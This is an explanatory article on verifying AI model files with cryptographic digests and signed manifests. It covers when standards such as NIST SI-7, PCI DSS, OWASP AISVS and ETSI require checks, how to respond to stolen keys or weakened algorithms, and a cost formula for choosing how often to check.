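# How often to check the integrity of AI models, and when a change of hands calls for a new check

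## What a model integrity check compares

A model integrity check tests whether an AI model's files are still the ones that someone approved. A program computes a short number, called a digest, from each file and compares it with the digest that the approver recorded earlier. If the two differ, the file has changed. Linux distributions have protected their software packages in a similar way for decades, and the method works for AI models with little adjustment.

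There is more reason to check the integrity of models than of most software. A programmer can read suspicious source code, but nobody can reliably tell whether someone has tampered with a model by looking at its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), said in the OpenSSF interview *Signing the Future* (2026) that users find out a model is malicious only when they run it. Comparing digests avoids this problem because it requires only a trustworthy record of what the weights were, and nobody has to understand them. How often an organisation should compare digests, and whether it should do so when a model changes hands, depends on what a match establishes.

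### The files, and who holds them

A large language model comes as a directory of files. The largest hold the weights, and the others are small text files. The configuration gives the number and size of the model's layers, which the software needs to assemble the weights. The tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces that the model can process. The chat template arranges a conversation, including the operator's instructions and the user's messages, into the single stream of text that the model takes as input. Some deployments add an adapter, a comparatively small file of extra weights that specialises a general model for one job. Each of these is a model artefact, meaning a file that shapes what the deployed model does. A file's size is a poor guide to its importance, since a chat template of a few kilobytes affects every answer.

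The files rarely stay with the people who made them. Google (2025) describes three stages, in which one team trains a large foundation model, a second fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular task), and a third builds the result into an application. The teams may well work for different companies. Below, *developer* means whoever trains or fine-tunes the model. A *model hub*, such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, stores and distributes models. A *cloud host* runs them on machines it rents out, and a *deployer* puts a model into service for its own users.

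The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body, uses the broader categories of producers, distributors and consumers. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) notes that a consumer who builds a new model from an old one also becomes a producer and takes on a producer's duties. For integrity, legal ownership matters less than custody, which is the practical power to read, replace or alter an artefact. The developer, hub, cloud host and deployer may each have custody of a copy of the same model at once.

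### Digests, manifests and signatures

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and computes a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice for models, produces 256 bits, written as 64 characters. The same file gives the same digest on every machine, and even the smallest edit gives a very different one. For example, the digest of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody has published a workable way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 digest as a given one, so a check can compare 64 characters instead of many gigabytes.

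A model has many files, so the approving party records their digests in a manifest, a list that pairs each file's name with its digest. Every later check uses these as the reference digests. However, an intruder who can alter the weights can often alter a manifest stored beside them.

To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to compute a value from the manifest. Anyone who has the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed this manifest and that nobody has edited it since. Once the manifest is verified, it can be used to check the files for changes.

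### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

There was no common way of doing this for models until 2025. In April of that year, Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and OpenSSF released a stable signing library. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the file format as a standard that other software could implement. The standard works in five steps.

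1. The signer's software reads every file in the model's directory and computes a digest for each. This is the slow part. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the documentation of the library's hashing functions, the time grows in proportion to the model's size on disk.
2. The software writes the file paths and digests into a manifest, in a standard form of statement known as in-toto.
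3. The signer signs the whole manifest once.
4. The software saves the manifest, the signature and the material that a verifier needs to check it (a public key or a certificate) in one separate file, which can travel alongside the model. The model's own files stay exactly as they were.
5. The receiver's software checks the signature first. If it is valid, the software computes fresh digests from the files on the receiver's disk and compares them with the signed ones. CoSAI sets the rule for passing: every component has to match.

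One signature over the full list of a model's files authenticates the combination as well as each file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if each file were signed separately, users could combine signed files that their maker never meant to go together. For example, someone could pair this month's weights with last year's tokenizer, and both files would pass because each signature is genuine.

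Red Hat also ran a small demonstration in which its engineers signed IBM's Granite 3.2 model with two billion parameters, verified it, deleted the configuration file and tried to verify it again. The second attempt failed with the message "Signature mismatch" because the directory no longer matched the signed list. That wording could lead an operator to suspect the signature, which was still valid.

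An organisation can sign with a bare key pair, a certificate it issued to itself, or the certificate system it already runs. The library's default is Sigstore, an open-source service designed so signers don't have to guard a long-lived key. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity and expires after about ten minutes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also describes a public log of signing events. A rogue employee who signs a model in the company's name leaves an entry there, but someone has to notice it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to monitor the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

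A signature can be trusted only if the system that issues and checks the keys is secure. In December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed a flaw in Sigstore that could have let an attacker with a single stolen login token keep forging valid signatures indefinitely. Chainguard, a security company, had reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. Receivers who verify signatures with old software do not benefit from those fixes, so the verification tool also needs updating.

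### One altered number in 140 gigabytes

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored as a two-byte (16-bit) number, has 140 gigabytes of weights. If the developer splits them over 30 files, each file is about 4.7 gigabytes and holds about 2.3 billion numbers. The 30 digests, one for each file, total 960 bytes.

Now somebody changes one number in file 17. The receiver's software finds the manifest's signature valid, since the manifest is untouched. It then recomputes the digests. Twenty-nine of the weight files match, and so do the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template. The check fails because the new digest of file 17 differs from the signed one, on average in about 60 of its 64 characters.

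The receiver now knows that file 17 differs from the file the developer signed, but the digest does not show which of the file's 2.3 billion numbers changed. If the signer asks the library to hash the weights in one-gigabyte pieces, the manifest has 150 entries for them, and a mismatch narrows the search to a stretch of at most 500 million numbers.

The digest also doesn't show how much damage a change does. Suppose the altered weight was 0.01, in the common bfloat16 format. Flipping its least significant bit shifts the value by less than one percent, and probably no user would ever notice. Flipping the top bit of its exponent turns it into roughly 3.4 × 10³⁶, which could wreck the model's output. Both edits change the digest equally thoroughly. Since an integrity check reliably detects that a file changed but can't show whether the change matters, a sensible operator treats any mismatch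 as a failure and investigates afterwards.

An intruder who understands the scheme will not stop at the weights. The outcome then depends on what else the intruder controls.

| What the intruder does | Signature on the manifest | Digests against the manifest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters one weight in file 17 | Valid | One mismatch | Check fails |
| Alters the weight and corrects its line in the manifest | Invalid | Not reached | Check fails |
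| Does both and signs the new manifest with another key | Valid only for the intruder's key | All match | Check fails if the receiver insists on the developer's key |
| Does both and signs with the developer's stolen key | Valid | All match | Check passes |

The outcome in the third row depends on which signatures the receiver accepts, because a receiver who accepts any valid signature will accept the intruder's.

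### Where the reference comes from

A download page often prints a digest next to the file, and the receiver computes the file's digest to see whether the two agree. A match shows only that the supplier's file agrees with the supplier's digest. That is a reasonable check for a broken download, but it gives very little protection against an attacker, because anyone who could replace the model on that page could also replace the digest with the correct one for the malicious file.

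A digest that the receiver recorded earlier is better, but it also has a limit. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, discusses the files in which programmers record the digests of the packages they depend on. Such a record shows that the bytes have not changed since the programmer made it, but not that they were the right bytes to begin with. If the deployer's first copy of a model was a fake, the same fake will pass every later check.

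Encrypting the download does not help with this either. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that encryption protects a model in transit but not from changes made after the connection ends.

The receiver therefore needs a reference that the supplier of the file could not have rewritten. A signature provides one if the receiver already knows whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *model_signing*, the general documentation for its signing library, gives default settings for hashing and signing but none for verifying, on the ground that no sensible default exists, so the user has to supply the key, certificate or identity. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its signed Granite models, has users enter the exact address of the IBM account that signed them. A model's name on a hub does not establish who supplied it. Hugging Face has carried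 several uploads under the name of Meta's Llama models, one from Meta and others from security researchers who, as Maruseac told OpenSSF, wanted to prove this.

NVIDIA, which runs a model catalogue called NGC, distinguishes between the two kinds of comparison in its documentation. Its packaged models automatically check the digests of their own downloads. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate, complementary procedure, using a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as its example. The user downloads the model, its signature file and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs one command over the three. All three come from NVIDIA's servers, so a deployer who fetches them at the same time gets a less independent check than the procedure might suggest. It would be better to use a copy of the certificate saved earlier or to confirm the certificate by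 another route.

Many users will leave verification to the hub, which can check the signature when a developer uploads a model and display a badge on the model's page. Sigstore treats relying on the hub and running the verification oneself as legitimate choices, depending on whom the user trusts. However, users who rely on the badge could be deceived by the hub, and preventing that is one of the main purposes of a signature.

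### Four claims that people confuse

When an engineer reports that a model "passed verification", listeners may take this to mean that the files are unaltered, that they come from the named publisher, that they were made by the stated process, or that the model behaves acceptably. A passing check is much stronger evidence for some of these claims than for others.

CoSAI divides signed statements about a model, which it calls attestations, into three classes. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. The third class covers any other property, such as a benchmark score. Every claim includes the identity of whoever vouches for it. Cryptography can confirm who made the statement, but the receiver has to decide whether to believe that party. CoSAI wants receivers to decide this before they look at the signature, and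 to withdraw trust from anyone whose claims turn out to be false.

An integrity check best supports the claim that the files haven't changed between the moment the producer signs them and the moment the consumer verifies them. It doesn't cover a backdoor trained into the model before signing, or changes to the copy in memory after loading. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, whereas CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its release. Even signing at the end of training relies on the training machines having been clean. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged a colleague's training run by corrupting a saved copy of the model.

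Checking that files come from the named publisher means verifying the signature and reading carefully whose it is. Meta developed Llama 3.1, but NVIDIA signed the copy in NGC, so the signature confirms that NVIDIA published those files and gives no assurance from Meta. A valid signature also does not always prove that the publisher released the files. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, notes that when a registry signs whatever its users upload, a release that an attacker pushes with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

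The claim about process needs separate evidence, because a digest doesn't show how a file was made. That evidence is provenance, a record of how, from what and by whom an artefact was made, ideally signed by the system that made it. An accurate record can still give false comfort. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used package for computer vision. As Nesbitt recounts, the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release workflow and carried valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token, and its lack of attestations helped investigators tell the two batches apart. The attestations gave no warning about the first batch, because it had in fact come from the workflow they described.

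Comparing files cannot establish that a model behaves acceptably. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can sign a test score together with the model's digest, which stops anyone from attaching the score to a different model undetected, but the score is only as reliable as the test. Someone has to run the model to learn how it behaves. Repeating such tests is re-evaluation, which is separate from an integrity check and usually takes far more resources.

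The testers' results still apply to the files on the disk as long as today's digests match those of the version they tested. If the digests don't match, the results describe a different model, and the deployer has no current evidence about the one on the disk. For many deployers, this may be the most practical reason to check.

The OMS format is currently used mainly for integrity claims. Each signature file holds a single statement, so a model that went through many transformations could end up with a few weight files and tens of attestation files. Maruseac told OpenSSF in July 2026 that version 2 is meant to combine test results, conversion records and other claims in one file. His group had not yet settled on the format. One early proposal put each claim on its own line, which anyone could have deleted.

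### Which files belong in the signed set

A signature covers only the files on its list, so the list should include every artefact that shapes the model's behaviour: weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template, any adapter, and any code that comes with the model. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) found in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that signing only part of a release, such as the weights, leaves templates and metadata unprotected, and that signing and checking the whole bundle closes the gap.

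By default, the OMS library hashes everything in the directory except the bookkeeping files of the version-control system git. Signers can exclude other paths. Sigstore intends this option for files that don't affect the model's behaviour or won't be distributed with it, and gives a README file as an example. The software cannot check whether an excluded file is harmless, so a receiver who sees "verification succeeded" should also look at what the signer left out.

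Checking for added files is as important as checking for altered ones. Software that loads a model may pick up a file just because it has the expected name, so an extra file can change the model's behaviour while every signed file stays intact. IBM tells users to make sure, before verifying a model, that they have not added, removed or modified anything. CoSAI suggests that hubs reject uploads containing components not listed in the manifest. Hubs often store the same weights in several file formats, and the one reasonable exception to checking everything is that a user who loads only one format can verify that one and skip the rest.

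A model's signature does not cover anything stored outside its directory, such as the standing instructions that a deployer puts before every conversation, which also influence the model's behavior. The deployer can use the same tools to make a separate manifest for these instructions, because the library treats a model as just a collection of files. Maruseac's group plans to extend signing to datasets and to the instruction files that AI agents read.

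Conversion creates a gap that is easier to overlook. Many people who run models on their own machines use a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At four bits per weight, the 140 gigabytes of the earlier example shrink to about 35. The converted weights are new files with new digests, and the developer's signature does not cover them. The receiver cannot always check them by repeating the conversion. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) shows that the output depends on the conversion recipe, the sample data used for calibration, and the software and hardware, so the same signed original can yield different bytes on different platforms. Whoever makes the quantised copy therefore has to sign it, and a deployer who runs that copy is trusting the converter as well as the developer.

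## When standards say a check should run

A signed manifest protects a deployer only if someone compares the files with it, so the deployer has to decide when to do that. A scheduled check runs at set times, such as every Sunday night. An event-triggered check runs when something happens, such as a model being loaded or a new version arriving. Each can catch changes that the other would miss or find late. If an intruder alters a file on Monday, a Sunday check will not find the change for six days. If the deployer checks only when it loads a model, an altered spare copy on a disk could go unnoticed for a year.

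Rules for ordinary software often give a number for the schedule. The main AI documents mostly name events and leave the number out.

### One control with three options

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use and many companies adopt by choice. Each control is a short instruction with blanks for the organisation to fill in. Control SI-7 calls for tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. An addition to it, SI-7(1), covers when to check for such changes.

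Open Security Architecture's *SI-07 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity* reproduces the control's wording. The organisation names what it will check, which could include model artefacts, although the control never mentions AI. It then chooses one or more times to run the check: at startup, at transitional states or security-relevant events that it defines, or at a frequency that it sets.

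NIST's examples of transitional states, reprinted in myctrl.tools' *SI-7(1) Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity*, are startup, restart, shutdown and abort. Its examples of security-relevant events include the installation of new hardware, software or firmware, and the identification of new threats to which the organisation's systems are susceptible. For a model, the nearest equivalent of startup is loading, and a new model version naturally counts as an installation. The example about new threats is less obvious, because it calls for a check when nothing on the deployer's own machines has changed.

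SI-7(1) is in NIST's baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems. A baseline is the minimum set of controls for a system whose failure would do a given degree of harm. An organisation can still meet the control with very few checks. If it selects only "at startup", and its model server runs from March to November without a restart, it will check the model once in eight months.

The baselines also leave the choice of method open. NIST's guidance for SI-7 lists parity checks and cyclic redundancy checks alongside cryptographic hashes. Those older techniques catch accidental damage, but an attacker can easily make a change that they do not detect. A separate addition, SI-7(6), calls for cryptographic mechanisms, and another, SI-7(12), calls for verification before software runs, but NIST includes neither in any baseline. An organisation that applies SI-7(1) to a model should therefore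 specify cryptographic digests itself, and should probably select loading as one of its events.

### Weekly and monthly checks of ordinary software

FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services, has filled in NIST's blanks. It set the frequency to "at least monthly" in the version that Cloudaware's *SI-7(1) Integrity Checks (M)(H)* reproduces. According to myctrl.tools, it also specified that the selection must include security-relevant events. A cloud provider under those values had to run checks both on a schedule and at such events.

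The monthly figure still appears in compliance tools, but FedRAMP's current list, *System and Information Integrity (SI)*, no longer includes it. The list, which uses NIST's May 2026 catalogue, keeps SI-7(1) in the baselines for Class C and Class D services but sets no frequency for it, so providers working from the list have to choose their own.

A newer FedRAMP scheme, the 20x pilot, has shorter intervals for a broader check that covers the provider's security as a whole. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* requires providers in the pilot to validate the security indicators of their machine-based resources at least every seven days, or every three days at a higher level. One indicator, in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), is that providers make changes by redeploying version-controlled resources instead of editing them directly, wherever reasonable. A provider that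 handles models this way never has a legitimate reason to edit weights in place, so any mismatch in production should be investigated. FedRAMP wrote these deadlines for cloud services in general, but the pilot accepted some AI services, so an AI provider could have to meet them.

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, applies to businesses that handle card payments. Requirement 11.5.2 of version 4.0.1, as given on WithPCI's page, requires them to compare critical files at least once a week and to use tools that alert staff to unauthorised changes, additions and deletions. Detecting additions matters for models too, since an extra file can change how a model behaves.

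The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 11.5.2* describes critical files as ones that seldom change, so an unexpected edit may be a sign of a break-in. Monitoring tools typically come with a list of critical files for the operating system, but the business has to identify those of its own applications. Model weights fit the description of critical files well. A payment company that uses a model to screen transactions for fraud could reasonably add the weights to its list, and the weekly comparison would then cover them.

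Some US defence configuration rules also set a weekly interval. STIG View's *SRG OS 000363 GPOS 00150* lists a rule that a file integrity tool must verify the baseline configuration of Oracle Linux 7 at least weekly. The corresponding rule for Amazon Linux 2023 requires only routine checks, so two administrators working under the same general requirement may have quite different duties.

The FedRAMP and PCI rules were written for ordinary software, and models differ from it in ways that affect how often to check them. An operating system has many thousands of files, and legitimate updates change some of them every month, so staff have to sort expected changes from suspicious ones. A released model has a few very large files that should stay the same until the next release. Reading these files takes longer, but checks should produce fewer false alarms. The way people attack models gives no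 particular reason to check weekly or monthly.

### What the AI documents ask for

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its guidance on web security, gives the most exact instruction on timing. Version 1.0 of its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists 191 testable requirements. Requirement 3.1.3, in the chapter *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, requires the deployer to verify signatures and digests both at deployment admission, when the system that launches software decides whether to accept a release, and on load, when the serving program reads the files into memory. The deployer must reject any artefact that is unsigned, altered or mismatched.

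Checking a model's files at loading as well as at admission can catch changes made in between. Suppose a deployer admits a model on Monday and copies it to shared storage. On Wednesday, an intruder alters a weight file in that storage. On Friday, traffic rises and the deployer starts an extra server, which loads the model from the shared storage. The check on load catches the alteration. Without it, the extra server would answer users with the altered model while the older servers continued to use the original.

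OWASP places requirement 3.1.3 at Level 1 of its three levels, which it recommends for every AI system, including low-risk internal tools. Levels 2 and 3 add checks during development. At Level 2, developers verify a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, before they use it in a training run. At Level 3, developers doing multi-stage fine-tuning verify the output of each stage before the next begins. A test environment can therefore schedule its checks at the handoffs between stages.

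*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, is a standard from the European standards organisation ETSI. It says developers "shall" release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others, but does not say when recipients should check their files against these hashes. It also says developers "should" document a suggested review frequency, along with other information such as training data sources and likely failures. A developer could use this entry to suggest how often to check the files, although ETSI does not specify what the review should include.

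ETSI also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat their security testing. This event-triggered re-evaluation should come with new reference digests, because otherwise the deployer's next integrity check will report a legitimate update as tampering.

In March 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance on AI supply chains. The guidance, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, advises organisations to validate models when they retrieve them and to verify and test each new version before approving it. It also recommends initial and periodic performance testing, which re-evaluates the model but does not compare files. The agencies warn that these tests are invalid if someone has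 tampered with the data used for comparison. A deployer can guard against that by also keeping digests of the test sets.

RAND, an American research institute, gives the least specific advice on timing. In its list of security controls for model weights, it asks organisations to "regularly verify and validate" the weights' integrity (MW.DIDV-1), using hashing, checksums and digital signatures (MW.DIDV-2). "Regularly" suggests a schedule but doesn't set an interval, so a company could check hourly or yearly and claim to comply.

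HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, ties the check to an event instead. For AI systems, it requires checking the hashes or signatures of downloaded models before use, and doing the same for datasets, software packages and tools such as plugins.

| Document | When to check the files | Interval | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SI-7(1) | Startup, chosen events, a set frequency, or several of these | The organisation sets it | US federal agencies, for moderate- and high-impact systems |
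| FedRAMP's earlier values | Security-relevant events and a schedule | At least monthly | Cloud providers seeking US government approval |
| PCI DSS 11.5.2 | On a schedule | At least weekly | Businesses that handle card payments |
| OWASP, AISVS 1.0 | Deployment admission and every load | None | Voluntary |
| ETSI, EN 304 223 | No occasion given for the recipient | None, but developers should suggest a review frequency | Voluntary |
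| NCSC-NZ and partners | Retrieval and each new version | None | Advisory |
| RAND | "Regularly" | None | Advisory |
| HITRUST | Before a downloaded model is first used | None | Organisations seeking its certification |

Although ETSI EN 304 223 uses the word "shall", a company has to follow its provisions only if it claims to conform or if a law or contract requires it to. National standards bodies had to adopt the standard and withdraw conflicting ones by 30 September 2026, but this duty did not apply to companies. OWASP suggests using AISVS in procurement, and a buyer who writes requirement 3.1.3 into a contract makes it binding on that supplier.

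Binding law is less specific. Open Security Architecture matches SI-7 with parts of three articles of the European Union's AI Act, none of which sets an interval for checking files. Article 14 concerns human oversight. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, and Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

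### Should an AI standard set a number?

None of the five AI documents in the table sets a numeric interval for checking a model's files.

Setting a specific interval between checks makes a rule enforceable. An auditor can look at the log of a weekly check and see whether any gap is longer than seven days, but cannot measure "regularly". Scheduled checks also cover the old versions that deployers keep in case an update fails. These may not be loaded for months, and checks triggered by events such as loading could miss them for that long. An altered file is evidence that somebody has gained the power to alter files, and a daily check could expose that intruder sooner than a check at the next load, perhaps before the intruder reaches anything else.

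One argument against a fixed interval between checks is that changing a model's file on disk usually has no effect until a server next loads it into memory. If every load includes a check, the altered file never reaches users. A company that restarts its servers every hour would then gain little protection from a weekly rule, while a hospital that runs one server for a year might gain a lot. Some organisations will also check only monthly because that is all the rule requires, even if a month of tampered answers would be disastrous for them.

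The time needed for hashing is a weaker objection. Reading 140 gigabytes takes minutes on ordinary storage, and a deployer can do it when usage is low.

The argument against setting the same checking frequency for everyone seems sound to me, but it does not justify leaving the frequency unspecified.

PCI DSS offers a workable compromise in a neighbouring requirement, 11.6.1, which covers tampering with online payment pages. AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model* describes a detection mechanism that must work at least weekly or at a frequency set by a targeted risk analysis. A standard for models could likewise set a default and let organisations depart from it if they write down why. ETSI's suggested review frequency could be the default, although a developer knows little about how securely each customer stores the model.

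### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST may eventually provide such a default. It is writing overlays for AI, which adapt the general SP 800-53 controls to particular uses. An overlay can recommend values for the blanks in a control, including how often a check should run.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* records that NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, following an executive order of 29 September directing US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The abbreviation changed from COSAiS to COSIS, and earlier documents keep their old titles.

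The most detailed text, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), is still an outline, dated January. It covers predictive AI and gives equipment maintenance and job applicant screening as examples. NIST proposes to include SI-7 and also SI-7(5), which calls for an automatic response to an integrity violation, such as shutting the system down. SI-7(1) is not on the list, but NIST assumes that the organisation already applies the moderate baseline, which contains it, so the organisation would still have to choose when checks run.

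Adding SI-7(5) would be a real change, because NIST currently includes it only in the high baseline. An operator of a moderate-impact system would have to decide in advance what happens when a digest doesn't match. Stopping the service may be the right response for a model that screens job applicants, while the operator of a model that predicts equipment failures might prefer to return automatically to an earlier, verified version.

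The outline leaves open whether NIST will recommend a frequency. Of the eleven controls in its sample table, only vulnerability scanning has a mark in the column for recommended values. SI-7 appears in a separate list without details.

The work is also behind schedule. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. The project page, last updated on 20 October, lists no draft later than the outline. NIST plans a separate volume for generative AI, which would cover large language models, and hopes to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow.

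### When a key or an algorithm loses trust

NIST's example of a newly identified threat covers a case that a schedule is poorly suited to. Suppose a developer discovers that someone has stolen its signing key. The deployer's files and their signatures haven't changed since yesterday, but the signatures no longer prove who made them. Repeating the usual verification would not help, because a manifest forged with the stolen key would pass.

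The deployer needs evidence that does not depend on the key, and the dates determine what evidence it has. Suppose the deployer received a model in March, verified it and stored the digests in a separate system. The developer can show that the key was safe until the start of June. The deployer installed an update in July, and the developer announced the theft of the key in August. The deployer can proceed as follows.

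1. It finds every model that relies on the stolen key. At its highest level, AISVS asks for records that include the fingerprint of each signature, which makes this a quick search.
2. It stops accepting the key for new deliveries. If it forgets this step, the thief can continue to supply models that pass.
3. It compares the March model with the digests it stored in March. A match shows that the files are the ones it approved before the theft.
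4. It treats the July update as unverified. The thief could have signed it, so the deployer asks the developer for the correct digests through a separate channel, or returns to the March version in the meantime.
5. It obtains new signatures. The developer signs the models again with a new key, using digests from its own protected archive, and the deployer confirms that the new manifest for the March model lists the same digests as the old one.

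Sigstore's short-lived keys reduce the danger of theft, but a flaw Chainguard disclosed in December could have let an attacker keep forging signatures. Receivers may therefore have to run the same exercise when the service behind the keys fails.

If a flaw in a signature algorithm lets an attacker forge signatures without stealing signers' keys, every signer who uses the algorithm is exposed, including those who kept their keys secure. The digests that a deployer stored earlier still work because they come from a hash function, not the signature algorithm. The deployer can check its existing models against them while signers move to another algorithm.

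A flaw in the hash function would be worse for integrity checks, though the damage depends on which attack it allows. In a collision attack, someone constructs two files with the same digest. A dishonest supplier could have a harmless model approved and later swap in a harmful one, but an outsider could not use the attack to replace an honest model that already exists. In a second-preimage attack, someone constructs a different file with the same digest as an existing one. The old reference digests would then no longer show that a file is unchanged, and the deployer would have to find a clean copy by other means, such as an offline backup. As a precaution, the deployer can record two digests for each file at approval, from hash functions of different design such as SHA-256 and SHA-3. This adds little work because the software can compute both while it reads the file once.

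These cases have recently become more pressing. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, that significantly weakens a signature scheme called HAWK. The researchers reported that the finding did not affect any production system. A deployer could confirm this for its own models by looking up which algorithm their signatures use.

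The next announcement was much harder to act on. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods, so it is unknown whether the findings affect model signatures. The weaknesses could be in an algorithm that signs models or in encryption that plays no part in signing.

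The companies explain that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. When a key is stolen, the deployer can still trust signatures from before the theft. But if a signature algorithm turned out to be among those affected, even old signatures would be in doubt, because anyone who found the flaw earlier could already have used it. The deployer would then need other evidence to support an old signature, such as a digest obtained from the developer in person or through another trusted route.

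The statement gives no reason for an emergency, because the companies see no immediate threat to the public and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Those standards rest on different mathematics and include signature algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, and their critical systems earlier. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same move. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the agency also wants these operators to build crypto-agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it.

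A proportionate response for a deployer of AI models is to list the algorithms its signatures use, compare its models once with digests stored independently, and ask its suppliers when they will sign with a post-quantum algorithm. When the new signatures arrive, it should keep the old manifests, because they record which files it approved before anyone had reason to doubt the old signatures.

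## Choosing an interval by risk

If a standard sets no interval, the organisation has to choose one according to risk, which it can do with a short calculation. Checking more often costs more, but it reduces the cost of unnoticed alterations, which grows each day. The best interval minimises the sum of these two costs.

### The formula

Let T be the number of days between checks and c the cost of one check in dollars, so that checking costs c/T a day. Suppose that alterations happen at random, on average λ times a day, and that each costs h dollars for every day until a check finds it. The time between an alteration and its detection is the exposure window. An alteration is as likely to happen just after a check as just before the next one, so the exposure window averages half an interval, and an average alteration costs hT/2. Multiplying by λ gives the expected loss per day. The total is:

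cost per day = c/T + λhT/2

Making the interval slightly longer saves checking costs at a rate of c/T² and adds expected losses at a rate of λh/2. The total stops falling when the two rates are equal, which gives:

T = √(2c/(λh))

At this interval, the organisation spends as much on checks as it expects to lose through late detection. Because of the square root, the best interval, T, only halves if an undetected alteration becomes four times as costly.

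The reasoning comes from industrial reliability. In 1963, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out when to inspect a system whose failures only an inspection can reveal. Kaio and Osaki's *Inspection policies* (1988) restates their model, which uses the same two costs but lets the failure rate change over time. Finding the exact solution takes trial and error. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* approximates it by treating the checks as a continuous flow. In Kaio and Osaki's version of this method, the best number of checks per day is √(rh/(2c)), where r is the failure rate at that moment. When r is constant, this gives the formula above.

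If a newly disclosed flaw in a deployer's storage software makes tampering nine times as likely, the deployer should check three times as often until it has installed the fix. Using the shortcut adds very little to the cost. In a numerical example, Kaio and Osaki compared three approximate methods with the exact schedule, and all three came within half a percent of the lowest cost.

### Two invented cases

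The figures in this table are invented. The production model serves customers, and someone tampers with it once every fifty years on average. More people can write to the test model's storage, so tampering is five times as frequent there, but each day it goes undetected wastes only some staff and machine time.

| | Production | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check (c) | $2 | $2 |
| Alterations (λ) | 0.02 a year | 0.1 a year |
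| Cost of an undetected alteration (h) | $50,000 a day | $200 a day |
| Best interval | 1.2 days | 8.5 days |
| Total cost at that interval | $3.31 a day | $0.47 a day |
| Best interval if λ is ten times higher | 9 hours | 2.7 days |
| Best interval if λ is ten times lower | 3.8 days | 27 days |

The production figure uses λ as a daily rate, which is 0.02/365, or about 0.000055. Multiplying that by $50,000 gives a λh of 2.74. Then 2c/(λh) is 4/2.74, or 1.46, and its square root is 1.2.

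Rounding the interval to a convenient schedule adds little cost. A daily check of the production model costs about 2% more than a check every 1.2 days, the best interval, and a weekly check of the test model is also within about 2% of its minimum. Much longer intervals are expensive. If the deployer checked the production model weekly, as some rules for ordinary software specify, the total cost would be $9.88 a day, three times the minimum. Checking every 30 days would raise it to about $41 a day.

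These are averages over many years, most of which would have no alteration. An alteration would cost about $30,000 on average at the best interval, and up to $60,000 if it happened just after a check.

### The unmeasured rate

The least certain input is λ. A deployer can look up its computing costs and estimate what a day of bad answers would cost, but nobody has measured how often people tamper with deployed models. In the table, raising λ from a tenth of the assumed rate to ten times that rate shortens the production interval from nearly four days to nine hours.

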